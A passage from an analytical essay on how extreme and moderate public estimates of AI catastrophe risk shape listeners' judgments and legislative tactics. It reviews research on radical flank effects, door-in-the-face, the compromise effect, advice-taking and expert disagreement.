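Moderates can also make radicals look worse. In the American experiment by Dasch and colleagues, support for an identically described violent group was 1.91 out of 7 when its companions were peaceful and 2.70 when they were violent too. Participants rated the group as more extreme when its companions were peaceful. This result supports Lermen's complaint about a similar inverse effect, but the British experiment did not clearly show the same loss of support.

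Researchers disagree about whether extreme protest tactics reduce support only for the activists who use them or also for their wider movement. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), a team including Nylund asked 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain about descriptions of climate protests. Extreme tactics turned participants against the activists, but the team found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint by Fuller and colleagues (2025), reports that such tactics reduced support for both the movement and its policies.

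### When people group the speakers

Moderates can influence whether people group them with radicals. *They're going too far*, a preprint about an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, reports that a radical group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, not when they endorsed them. The preprint also reports that distancing made the moderates seem less radical and easier to identify with.

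In Simpson's experiments, the moderates said nothing about the radicals and still gained a little. Together, the results suggest that moderates may benefit without commenting on the radicals when people read about two clearly different groups, and that openly supporting the radicals can cancel this benefit. Hubinger put the risk above 10 percent while backing Coxon's more alarming warning. If the Austrian result applies to estimates, he may have given up any benefit from looking more moderate than Coxon. He might reasonably think supporting a colleague he agreed with was worth losing that benefit.

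A 1961 theory helps explain why some listeners would group the speakers together whatever the moderate says. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland proposed that a person's opinion is better described as a range than as a point. The positions she would accept make up her latitude of acceptance, and those she objects to make up her latitude of rejection. She may have no firm view on others. People who care a lot about an issue tend to reject more positions.

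Two listeners who both put the risk from AI at 2 percent would look the same in a poll that asked only for their own estimates, but they might respond differently to higher ones. Suppose one accepts anything up to 5 percent, has no firm view on figures from 5 to 30, and rejects anything higher. She can dismiss a 95 percent estimate and still consider 10 percent. The other rejects everything above 5 percent, so he thinks both estimates are wrong and has little reason to care that one is further off.

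Sherif and Hovland also wrote about assimilation and contrast, but they used the terms for how a listener misjudges the distance between a message and her own opinion. A message near her opinion seems nearer than it is, and one she rejects seems further away. A speaker who says 10 percent may therefore sound more extreme than he is to a listener who rejects that estimate, even if nobody has mentioned 95 percent.

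The theory fits the hostile comments in Die Welt and the American experiment in which only sympathisers gave the moderates more support. But in Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the radicals' tactics helped the moderates about equally among Republicans and Democrats, even though Republicans liked the moderate groups less. Party membership may be a poor guide to what someone finds acceptable, or perhaps people start treating two groups as one only after months of hostile coverage.

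### A class of people and a named person

Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless found in 1992 that the same extreme example can push two judgments in opposite directions. After recalling a politician involved in a scandal, people trusted politicians in general less, but they trusted other politicians more when asked about them by name.

Schwarz and Bless argue that when people judge politicians as a group with a scandal-hit politician in mind, they include him because he belongs to the group, and the group looks worse. When they judge another individual politician, they can't include him in that person, so they use him as a standard for comparison, and most politicians look honest beside him.

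If people treat AI researchers in the same way, hearing Yampolskiy say 99 percent would lower a listener's opinion of people who warn about AI as a group, but raise her opinion of Hinton. Those who expect high estimates to help the middle ones and those who expect them to do damage could then both be right, the first about how individuals are judged and the second about how the group is judged. Viewers of a television report on "the doomers" are judging the group, while a senator questioning a witness is judging an individual, unless he has already decided that the witness is one of the doomers.

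In the experiments with protest groups, researchers mostly asked about individual groups by name, and this account predicts contrast for such questions. Dasch and colleagues did ask their American participants about the anti-fracking movement as a whole, and the answers did not depend on whether the groups were violent. Schwarz and Bless's account predicts that a violent group would make the movement look worse. Dasch and colleagues think the question may have been unclear, since the article had described two groups and no overall movement.

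The account also suggests that a middle estimate would be received better if it came from a named person. When a newspaper reports that the median AI researcher gives 10 percent, readers who remember another researcher's 99 percent may trust AI researchers in general less. If the 10 percent comes from Hinton, readers can compare him with Yampolskiy and find him cautious. Nobody seems to have tested this with estimates of AI risk, and readers may trust a survey median more than one person's estimate because it draws on many researchers.

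### How far a credible speaker can go

A high estimate may also persuade listeners directly. In 1966 Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko gave students an essay on how much sleep people need each night. The recommended amount ranged from eight hours, roughly what the students already believed, to none. Some students read that the author was a Nobel prize-winning physiologist, and others that he was the director of a YMCA.

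The students changed their minds most when the YMCA director recommended three hours of sleep, and less when he recommended fewer. The Nobel laureate was most persuasive when he recommended one hour, and his essay lost some of its effect only when he recommended no sleep at all.

So an expert can shift people's opinions a lot with a claim they would dismiss from somebody else, but even an expert's claim can be too extreme to persuade them. In the anchoring experiments, by contrast, absurd numbers shifted people's estimates at least as much as plausible ones, possibly because an anchor usually comes with no argument and no speaker to disbelieve, whereas a reader offended by an essay can dismiss its author as a fool.

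It's unclear how high an estimate of AI catastrophe can go before listeners reject it. The students had good reason to reject the most extreme recommendation because everyone knows how they feel after a night without sleep, but listeners have no such experience of superintelligent AI. They might accept a very high estimate from a respected scientist, or reject a fairly low one because the idea sounds like a film. Like the physiologist, Hinton won his Nobel prize for work in the field he is talking about. He might have persuaded more people with his independent impression of above 50 percent than with his adjusted 10 to 20 percent, while a campaigner without his reputation might have put them off with the higher figure.

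## Whether a rejected large demand helps a smaller one

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. People with middle estimates more often ask for measures such as a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety tests or open their systems to outside auditors. Most legislators would probably refuse a halt, and some campaigners hope that refusing it would make them more willing to vote for audits.

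Fundraisers and salespeople use a tactic of this kind called door-in-the-face, named after the householder who slams the door on a caller who asks for too much.

### The zoo trip

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues published the best-known experiments on the tactic in 1975. Their assistants stopped people on a university campus and asked some of them to work as unpaid counsellors at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week over at least two years. Everyone refused. The assistants then asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours instead, and 50 percent agreed. Among people asked only about the zoo, 16.7 percent agreed.

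Another group heard about both favours before answering and could agree to either, so they had not already turned down the two-year job when they considered the zoo trip. Only 25 percent agreed to the trip. If the job raised agreement simply by making two hours at the zoo look short, it should have done so here too.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied who made the small request. Among people who heard no large request, 31.5 percent agreed to the zoo trip. The figure was 55.5 percent when the same person made both requests, and 10.5 percent when a different person asked about the zoo.

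Cialdini argued that people feel they should return a concession. Someone who gives up on two years and asks for two hours seems to have backed down, and the listener can return the concession only by saying yes. This explains both of the weaker results. The people who heard about both favours together had seen no concession, and the people who met a new requester had received no concession from that person. Contrast alone doesn't explain why the requester's identity matters, since the zoo trip is equally short whoever proposes it.

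The groups had only about 19 to 24 people each, so some of these results are uncertain. In the second experiment, 10.5 percent is two people and 31.5 percent is six. That difference could easily be chance, so we can't conclude that one person's large request makes people less willing to help somebody else. The gap between 55.5 and 10.5 percent is much harder to explain by chance. The comparison between refusing the large favour and only hearing about it is less certain, because twelve people agreed in one group and six in the other.

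### Backing down or asking for less

A requester who lowers a request from two years to two hours makes a concession and also asks less of the listener. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) tried to separate the two in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*. Their assistants telephoned 77 second-year students about unpaid work at a mental health agency.

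Among students who heard only one request, 28.6 percent agreed. Others heard the usual sequence, a request for a two-year commitment followed by one for a single two-hour session, and 76.5 percent agreed to the session. A third set of students heard two requests for two hours each. In one version, the caller said the second job was less advantageous to him personally but just as important to the programme. This was a concession that saved the student no time, and 40 percent agreed. In the other version, he said the second job mattered just as much to him but was easier for the student, and 78.9 percent agreed.

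So the students responded to the second job being easier and hardly at all to the caller's concession, which is roughly the opposite of what Cialdini's explanation predicts. The easier job also led more of them to follow through, which suggests they were not just being polite on the telephone. Of all the students in each group, 57.9 percent kept an appointment to arrange the work when the second job was easier for them, 25 percent when only the caller had conceded, and 14.3 percent when there had been one request.

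But the concession was weak. Few students would feel obliged to a stranger because he would benefit less from their filing than from their counselling. Offering someone an easier job may also look like a concession, whatever the caller says about his own interests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that how much a request demands of people matters, but weaker evidence that concessions don't matter.

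Miller and colleagues also accept that simple contrast can't explain Cialdini's results. They suggest people may need to consider and refuse the large request before they use it as a comparison, and then feel relieved when the next request is smaller. The same person may need to make both requests, because otherwise listeners have no reason to compare them. This version of contrast needs nearly the same conditions as Cialdini's account, so it offers little to a moderate AI campaigner who hopes to benefit from somebody else's proposal for a halt.

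A French experiment suggests that neither explanation is complete. Terrier, Joule and Marfaing (2011), in *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request*, had an assistant approach 168 women at the University of Provence on behalf of a charity that helps people in need. The large request was to volunteer every weekend for at least a year, and the small one was to help on a single Saturday. The small request was accepted by 28.6 percent of the women who heard only that request and 52.4 percent of those who had first refused the large one.

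For some of the students, the assistant added to the large request that she understood some people could not accept it. Agreement to the Saturday request then fell to 31 percent, almost the same as with no large request. She told others that she had a hard time understanding how people could refuse, and agreement rose to 73.8 percent. The assistant had changed only how acceptable refusing seemed, since the requests were identical in all these groups and so were the contrast and the concession.

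Terrier and colleagues conclude that refusing a good cause makes people tense, perhaps from guilt or fear of looking selfish, and that they agree to the small request to relieve the tension. Few legislators would probably feel this way about refusing to halt an industry, because most of their colleagues would refuse too and they could give respectable-sounding reasons, such as competition with China. If they are comfortable refusing a halt, the French result suggests that asking for one first won't do much to help pass an audit law.

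Soares says some members of Congress praised his book privately but would not endorse it, and they may be an exception. A legislator who thinks the danger is real and still votes against a halt might feel uneasy enough to support audits. But since she already believed in the danger, she might have supported audits even if no one had proposed a halt.

### How much difference it makes

The basic effect has held up better than many findings in social psychology from the same period. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated Cialdini's third experiment with 410 people in Cologne. According to results that readers of the paper quote on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021), 51.3 percent agreed to the zoo trip after refusing the two-year job, 37.9 percent when they heard only the zoo request, and 29.6 percent after an equally small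 request.

Genschow writes in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* that the replication's pattern of results was almost exactly the same as the original study's. The order of the results does look similar, but making the large request first raised agreement to the zoo trip by 13 percentage points over asking for the trip alone, down from 21 in the original.

| Experiment | People per group (approx.) | Agreed to small request alone (%) | Agreed after refusing a large one (%) | Gain (points) |
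|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cialdini and colleagues, first | 24 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Cialdini and colleagues, second | 19 | 31.5 | 55.5 | 24.0 |
| Cialdini and colleagues, third | 24 | 33.3 | 54.1 | 20.8 |
| Miller and colleagues | 19 | 28.6 | 76.5 | 47.9 |
| Terrier and colleagues | 42 | 28.6 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Genschow and colleagues | 137 | 37.9 | 51.3 | 13.4 |

The largest experiment in the table, the Cologne one, found the smallest gain, and it is probably the best guide to the usual size of the effect. Its result works out to a correlation of about 0.13 between using the tactic and getting a yes. A meta-analysis of 89 comparisons, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), gives 0.14. A correlation of that size would result if about 43 percent of people agreed to a small request alone and 57 percent agreed after refusing a larger one.

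The effect on what people then did was weaker. Across 53 comparisons that measured behaviour, the correlation was 0.08, equivalent to compliance rising from 46 to 54 percent. A legislator's aide who says at the end of a meeting that audits sound reasonable has agreed only verbally, while the campaigner needs a vote, possibly months later.

Genschow and colleagues regard their result as support for Cialdini's theory of concessions, but it fits the contrast theory just as well. A person who follows one small request with another hasn't backed down, and hasn't made the zoo trip look easier by comparison. Both theories therefore predict that making another small request first won't help. To distinguish between them, the researchers would have needed to repeat Cialdini's second experiment, in which a different person made the small request.

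Researchers also disagree about whether starting with a more extreme demand helps. Terrier and colleagues cite a 1986 meta-analysis in which the effect did not grow in proportion to the size of the concession, though in later comparisons between experiments, larger concessions worked better. If those later comparisons are right, moving from a worldwide halt to an annual audit should work well, because the concession would be very large.

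### Conditions that politics rarely meets

According to Terrier and colleagues, the earlier meta-analyses show that the tactic works when one person makes both requests, one after the other, face to face and for the same good cause. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found an effect only when little time passed between the requests, and even under the best conditions the correlation was only 0.15.

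In the AI debate, demands for a halt and for an audit law usually come from different people. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a halt in a book, and weeks later someone from another organisation asks a legislator for audits. This resembles the part of Cialdini's second experiment in which a different person made the second request and the tactic failed. Miller and colleagues cite another 1975 experiment, by Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham, with the same result.

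The rule that the same person must make both requests may have exceptions. Improbable Research's *Terrier's new door-in-the-face technique* (2014) describes an experiment that Terrier and Marfaing designed with Marc-Olivier Boldi to test whether two people can make the two requests during the same interaction. Two witnesses at one hearing, the first asking for a halt and the second for audits, would be closer to that set-up than a book followed by a later meeting.

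Listeners might also treat different campaigners as one requester. A senator who thinks of everyone worried about AI as "the doomers" could hear one campaigner demand a halt and then another demand audits, and conclude that the doomers had backed down. But she would then be less likely to find the second campaigner moderate by comparison with the first. If she tells them apart, the second may seem sensible, but he hasn't given anything up, so she owes him no concession in return. The same listener is therefore unlikely to respond both to the contrast between speakers and to a sense of obligation, although campaigners sometimes talk as if the two effects would add together.

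The tactic is more likely to work when the same person makes both requests. Suppose a PauseAI volunteer asks a legislator to support a treaty that halts superintelligence work. She refuses, and he asks whether she would at least vote for independent audits. This meets most of the conditions, provided he seems to have given up on the treaty. If he calls the audits a step towards it, she may think he is asking for the first part of what she has just refused.

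Dillard and colleagues also reviewed experiments on foot-in-the-door, in which a small request comes before a large one, the reverse of door-in-the-face. The correlation was 0.17, slightly higher than for door-in-the-face, and it did not depend on the delay between the requests. These results suggest that a campaigner who wants a halt might do at least as well by asking for audits first. For the same reason, a legislator who opposes a halt might resist even a mild law.

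Most people who hear about a proposed halt never have to refuse it. A voter who reads about it in a newspaper is much like the people in Cialdini's first experiment who only heard about the two-year job. Other voters would welcome a halt, so they wouldn't refuse it either. In the experiments, researchers generally left out the few people who agreed to the large request.

The favours in these experiments also took up the listener's own time, whereas an audit law mostly costs AI companies money. A legislator who supports the law takes a political risk, which somebody else's proposal for a halt doesn't necessarily reduce. If the companies would fund her opponent over an audit law, knowing that they would oppose a halt more strongly won't reassure her much.

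A request for audits may not even meet the requirement of a good cause. Campaigners think of audits as protecting everyone, but Vance complained that regulation would help the established companies. A legislator who agrees with him won't feel guilty about refusing either request. UT Austin News' *Popular 'Door-in-the-Face' Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) also reports that the tactic could backfire among people who think less concretely. The future of superintelligence is abstract, so the tactic may work less well here than it does for a request about a trip to the zoo.

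### When the listener notices

Campaigners and legislators often deal with each other for years, and a tactic that wins one vote may make the next one harder to win. Wong and Howard (2018), in *Think twice before using door-in-the-face tactics in repeated negotiation*, ran experiments with students in Hong Kong and with British professionals with negotiating experience. In both groups, people who detected the tactic found the other side less trustworthy.

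*The Door in the Face Technique*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes the Hong Kong experiment. The researchers paired 180 students as buyers and sellers of a display screen, and told some of the buyers to start with an extreme offer and then retreat to a moderate one. Afterwards, the researchers taught some of the sellers about negotiating tactics and asked whether the buyer had used any. The same pairs then negotiated over a microchip, and sellers who had detected the tactic made tougher opening offers and got better deals. They were also more likely to ask for someone new when they could choose a partner for a joint project.

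Warier people may both notice a tactic sooner and bargain harder, so noticing it may not explain the whole difference. Still, a campaigner has more to lose than the buyers did, because she often asks a legislator to trust her on technical matters the legislator can't check. If she loses that trust, the legislator may also doubt her estimate of the risk.

The tactic of opening with a large demand to win a smaller one would be easy to detect in the AI debate, since some campaigners discuss their strategy in public. A legislator's aide who reads that PauseAI's strategy includes shifting the Overton window could decide that the demand for a halt is an opening bid. That would be unfair to most of the campaigners, who want a halt and would accept audits only as second best. But the aide can't tell a sincere campaigner who settles for less from one who planned to all along.

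Soares describes a different suspicion, in which politicians distrust people who predict extinction and then ask for very little. A campaigner who predicts extinction may look manipulative if he demands a halt and then settles for audits, or half-hearted if he asks only for audits from the start. Someone with a middle estimate who thinks audits are the right response, and can explain why, is less likely to face either suspicion.

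### The halt as one end of a menu

The compromise effect fits the AI debate better, because it doesn't depend on anyone refusing a request or feeling obliged. In 1989, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson proposed that people torn between options choose the one they can best justify, and that a middle option is easy to justify. In an experiment he published with Amos Tversky in 1992, people choosing between two Minolta cameras split evenly between one costing about $170 and a better one costing about $240. When another group was also offered a still better camera for about $470, 22 percent chose the cheapest, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the most expensive.

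The middle camera's share rose by only 7 points, but the expensive camera took some customers too. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the share who preferred the $240 one rose from 50 percent to 72 percent (57 / (57 + 22)). The $470 camera had made $240 seem a more reasonable price.

In the debate over AI laws, passing no law corresponds to the cheap camera, an audit law to the middle one and a halt to the expensive one. If 100 legislators who were evenly split between audits and no law responded like the camera buyers, 57 would choose audits once a halt was also available, 21 would choose the halt and 22 would choose no law. This shift wouldn't depend on who had proposed the halt or whether anyone had backed down.

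Simonson also found that the compromise effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others, as legislators have to. The political scientist Kaisa Herne reported in 1997 that the effect also appears when people choose between policies. But most research on it is about shopping, where the chooser usually wants to buy something.

Cialdini's first experiment included a rough test of the effect, although that was not its purpose. The people who heard about both favours together could choose two years at the detention centre, two hours at the zoo or nothing, which made the zoo trip the middle option. They chose it only slightly more often than people who heard only that request. The groups were too small to rule out a useful gain, but the result isn't surprising, since most of these people probably wanted to do nothing. Someone who doesn't want a camera won't buy the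 $240 one just because a more expensive one is on the shelf. A legislator who wants no AI law is in the same position, so the effect should mostly influence undecided legislators.

The compromise effect also requires all the options to be available at the same time. The camera buyers could choose the $470 model. Legislators usually vote for or against one bill at a time. If nobody has introduced a bill requiring a halt, or nobody thinks one could pass, they are choosing between audits and no law, and the audit law is the most demanding option they have.

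Demanding a halt that everybody considers absurd therefore can't do much for an audit law in this way, though it may still help through the contrast Lermen describes. Soares's attempt to make extinction a respectable concern would be more useful here, even though he wants a halt and not the compromise.

Even if a halt is a live option at first, it may not remain one. Suppose a committee considers all three options and the legislature then votes on audits alone. If the preference for audits remains after the halt is dropped, as many as 78 of the 100 hypothetical legislators might vote for them: the 57 who chose audits and the 21 who wanted a halt but would take audits over nothing. If the preference lasts only while the halt is under discussion, the vote goes back to 50–50. The camera experiment doesn't show which to expect, because nobody took the expensive model away and asked the buyers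 to choose again.

Opponents of an audit law can use the compromise effect too. If the AI companies offer to follow a voluntary code and nobody takes the halt seriously, legislators are choosing between no rules, the code and compulsory audits. The code is then the middle option, and legislators who want to look balanced can choose it. Audits would become the middle option again only if legislators were seriously prepared to pass something stricter, such as a halt.

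## What listeners do with estimates that span the whole scale

Suppose a listener hears five estimates of the risk from AI in one week: 0.01, 5, 10, 20 and 99 percent. If she averages them, she gets 26.8 percent. If she takes the median, she gets 10, and if she drops the lowest and highest and averages the rest, she gets 11.7. Without the 99, the average would have been 8.75 percent and the median 7.5. So the 99 triples the average but raises the median by only a third.

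The 99 has some effect even on a listener who discards it. If she always drops the highest and lowest estimates, she keeps the 20 when the 99 is included, but would otherwise have dropped it and ended up at 7.5 percent. An estimate of 30 percent would have had the same effect, so a speaker can't change her result further by going higher.

The 0.01 percent estimate hardly matters to a listener who thinks in percentage points, but it matters a lot to one who thinks in ratios. She might use a geometric mean, which multiplies the five estimates together and takes the fifth root, giving 4.0 percent. Without the 99 percent estimate the mean would be 1.8 percent, and without the 0.01 percent estimate it would be 17.7 percent, so the lowest estimate affects her average more than the highest does.

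A listener might instead decide that people whose answers differ this much are all guessing, and ignore them all. Critics of the high estimates expect this reaction.

### How people combine advice

In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students to date 24 historical events from the past 300 years. The students then saw each question again, with their own answer and two, four or eight answers from other students, and could change their own. They earned 25 cents for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

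The students kept their first answer in about 39 percent of cases, although fewer than one in twenty of those answers was correct. To see how they used the advice overall, Yaniv and Milyavsky compared the final answers with the results of several simple rules. With four or eight pieces of advice, the closest match came from dropping the one or two answers furthest from the student's own and averaging the rest, a rule they call egocentric trimming. With two pieces of advice, the median matched slightly better.

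The midpoint between the highest and lowest answers was the worst match in every group. For the five AI estimates, that midpoint is 49.5 percent, so a listener who hears that experts' estimates range from almost 0 to 99 percent is unlikely to settle on about 50 percent.

People trim around their own opinion rather than the consensus, and this makes a big difference. The table compares the listener from earlier, who puts the risk at 2 percent, with a man who already puts it at 60 percent. Each average includes the person's own estimate.

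| What the person does | Starts at 2%, hears all five | Starts at 2%, doesn't hear the 99 | Starts at 60%, hears all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages everything | 22.7% | 7.4% | 32.3% |
| Takes the median | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| Drops the furthest estimate, averages the rest | 7.4% | 4.3% | 38.8% |
| Drops the two furthest, averages the rest | 4.3% | 2.3% | 47.3% |
| Keeps own estimate | 2.0% | 2.0% | 60.0% |

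The woman whose own estimate is 2 percent drops the 99 percent estimate first. The man whose own estimate is 60 percent drops the 0.01 percent estimate first, then the 5 percent one, and keeps the 99 percent one. If both averaged all the estimates with their own, they would end up about 10 points apart. If each first drops the two estimates furthest from their own, they end up 43 points apart, and each may feel that the experts, apart from a few eccentrics, broadly agree with them.

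In a second experiment, with 75 students, a computer generated the advice. Each student saw one answer near their own and another three times as far away. The best single predictor of a student's final answers was their own first answer for 53 students, the near advice for 21, and the far advice for one.

The researchers kept even the far advice within the normal spread of answers, at a distance from the student's answer of 0.9 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, those percentiles were 1 and 25 percent, a gap of 24 points. By that measure, for a listener at 2 percent, near advice would be about 9 percent and far advice about 24 percent. A middle estimate of 10 percent would count as near, while 99 percent would be more than four times as far from the listener's answer as the far advice.

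People might learn to take outliers seriously if they kept turning out to be right. In *Combining advice*, Harries, Yaniv and Harvey (2004) gave people feedback on opinions, including outliers that were sometimes accurate. The feedback easily strengthened people's habit of discounting extreme opinions, but weakened it less easily. Listeners get no such feedback on extinction estimates, so most will presumably go on discounting the 99% estimate.

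People who know little about a subject may be more open to advice far from their own view. In the experiment with made-up advice, students who did worse on the history questions gave their own answers less weight and made more use of the far advice. Yaniv (2012) distinguishes more sharply between people who already have an opinion, and so overweight it, and people who have none, who consider all the opinions and look for the centre. Many of those who first heard about AI extinction odds in September 2026 had no estimate of their own that would lead them to discount distant ones. The high estimates could affect them more than they affect people who have followed the debate for years, at least if the newcomers look for the centre by averaging.

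An estimate that a listener heavily discounts can still move her more than one she trusts. Suppose the listener at 2 percent moves 40 percent of the way towards a speaker who says 10, but only 5 percent of the way towards one who says 99. The first speaker raises her estimate by 3.2 points and the second by nearly 4.9. This may be why people can discount extreme advice while extreme anchors still shift their answers.

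None of these experiments can rule out the reaction that critics expect. The students were estimating the dates of historical events, which they knew somebody could look up, and the researchers asked them for a number at the end, so they couldn't answer that nobody knows. Some who kept their first answers may have thought the other students were guessing too, but the data don't show how many.

### Deferring at a discount

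In an online discussion of AI forecasts, a participant whose estimate was near 5 percent described reaching it by deferring "at a discount". The participant found the arguments of people with high estimates persuasive, settled somewhat below their estimates, and then went lower still out of worry about groupthink. The participant noted that this discounting probably gives people with high estimates a reason to go even higher, so that listeners who discount end up closer to what those people believe.

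If listeners accept half of any figure they hear, a speaker who believes 40 percent and wants them to believe it too has to say 80. Once listeners suspect exaggeration and accept only a quarter, the speaker would have to say 160 percent, which is impossible. Exaggeration therefore stops working at some point, but by then listeners are also dividing honest speakers' figures by four.

This incentive depends on listeners discounting every estimate by the same fraction. If they trim extreme estimates, as the students did, a speaker who exaggerates risks having no influence and would do better to stay close to what the audience already thinks. Another person in the discussion agreed that the incentive could exist but didn't see anyone acting on it. Soares and Yudkowsky, at least, appear to mean what they say. But a listener can't check that, and suspecting exaggeration may itself make her discount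 more heavily.

### One wide range or several sharp numbers

Two experts can convey the same uncertainty in different ways. Both might say the risk is between 5 and 50 percent, or one might say 5 percent and the other 50. Researchers call the first case imprecision and the second conflict.

The psychologist Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people prefer imprecise information to conflicting information, even when the two are equally informative. They also considered sources who contradicted each other less credible than sources who agreed on a vague claim. This supports the critics, since the public debate about AI consists largely of people giving different precise estimates.

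Lower trust in experts does not necessarily make people less cautious. In a survey published in 2007, Laure Cabantous asked 78 French actuaries what they would charge to insure against various losses. They charged more when experts agreed on a range of probabilities than when the probability was precise, and they charged the most when experts disagreed.

The result did not hold for every kind of risk. In a similar experiment that Cabantous and three colleagues published in 2011, American insurers tended to charge more for conflicting estimates than for imprecise ones when the risk was a flood or a hurricane, but less when it was a house fire. AI catastrophe is more like the hurricane, in that it would hit everyone at once. But insurers lose money when they underprice a risk, which gives them a reason to take it seriously that voters lack until something happens.

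Giving a range seems to do little harm to a speaker's credibility. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020, and found that adding a numerical range to figures such as unemployment and the rise in global temperature lowered people's trust in those figures only slightly. A review of research on science communication from the same year, by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, found that disagreement among experts tended to have bad effects on audiences, while error ranges had neutral or good ones. The ranges in such studies are usually much narrower than 5 to 50 percent, and an expert who said "between 0 and 99" would probably lose listeners' trust.

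If ten people with middle estimates jointly said "between 5 and 30 percent", an audience would hear one somewhat imprecise estimate instead of ten different numbers. Yampolskiy would not join them, however, so the conflict with the high estimates would remain.

How much harm disagreement among experts does probably depends on how listeners explain it. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues studied such explanations in 2017, including incompetent experts, biased experts, and a world too complex and random for anyone to predict. Someone who blames incompetence has reason to dismiss every figure, while someone who blames bias may dismiss only the figures from people with something to gain. A listener who blames the complexity of the world can accept that 5 and 50 percent are both honest attempts, and may worry more because nobody can narrow the range.

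### What the experts disagree about

Listeners might find the figures less arbitrary if they knew why the experts differ. One possible reason is that some experts know little about AI safety. In Field's survey, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the basic AI safety idea that advanced systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. But this doesn't show that reading about safety makes people worry, since people who aren't worried have less reason to read about it. Field also divides the respondents into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

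If ignorance were the main reason for the disagreement, discussion should help, but it changed few minds in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave more detail in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change.

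The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end. The organisers looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the disagreement. The best one they found would be expected to close about one point of the 25-point gap.

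A listener who heard only "25 percent" and "0.1 percent" might well conclude that both sides had made their numbers up. The two groups were much closer when the organisers asked about the next 1,000 years, with the concerned group giving 40 percent and the sceptics 30. That question covered a broader set of bad outcomes, including some in which AI cuts the human population by at least half, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those for 2100. Still, both groups evidently thought AI could go very badly wrong, and much of their dispute may have been about when. It is also possible that their answers were close only because nobody has any idea what will happen in 1,000 years.

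Track records don't help listeners choose between the groups either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the tournament forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The more accurate experts also didn't give noticeably higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks than the less accurate ones.

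### The same people, asked again

Doubts about the numbers become much more serious if a person's estimate can change while their opinion stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on the public. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. These fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' answers, and Karger at first thought that the institute hadn't needed to recruit either group.

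In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, it asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The new medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

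Two percent is 1 in 50, so the estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, the first answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. No experiment on anchoring or contrast has found that hearing 99 percent changes estimates by anywhere near that ratio. But the estimate fell by only about 2 percentage points, and the people who gave it may have thought of both answers as "very unlikely."

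The institute changed the format and the examples together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. People discussing it online disagreed. One thought that odds remind people of lotteries and percentages of elections. Another suspected the examples, and wanted to see percentages tested with the rare events and odds with ordinary ones, such as a die landing on 5. When Karger's team tried removing the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number left, which suggests they wanted to say "as unlikely as anything on your list", whatever the list was.

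The examples could also have made the answers more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure for stings is about 1 in 50,000, so the example of a rare event raised her estimate and brought it much closer to the truth. This was one person's guess, and Karger says researchers don't yet know whether examples help on average. They can test this for stings and lightning, because the true rates are known, but not for extinction.

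### Whether this discredits the experts

The 600,000-fold drop came from the public. An employee of the institute, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but as of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

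Even a much smaller effect would matter. If the experts' 3 percent fell by a factor of only 1,000, it would become roughly 1 in 33,000, and few people would call that a reason to reorganise an industry. In the AI Impacts survey, rewording the extinction question made little difference to researchers' answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but every version asked for a percentage. Someone in the earlier discussion about discounting suspected that people use 5 percent to mean "can't rule it out". People who do this might be unable to say why they chose 1 in 20 and not 1 in 1,000.

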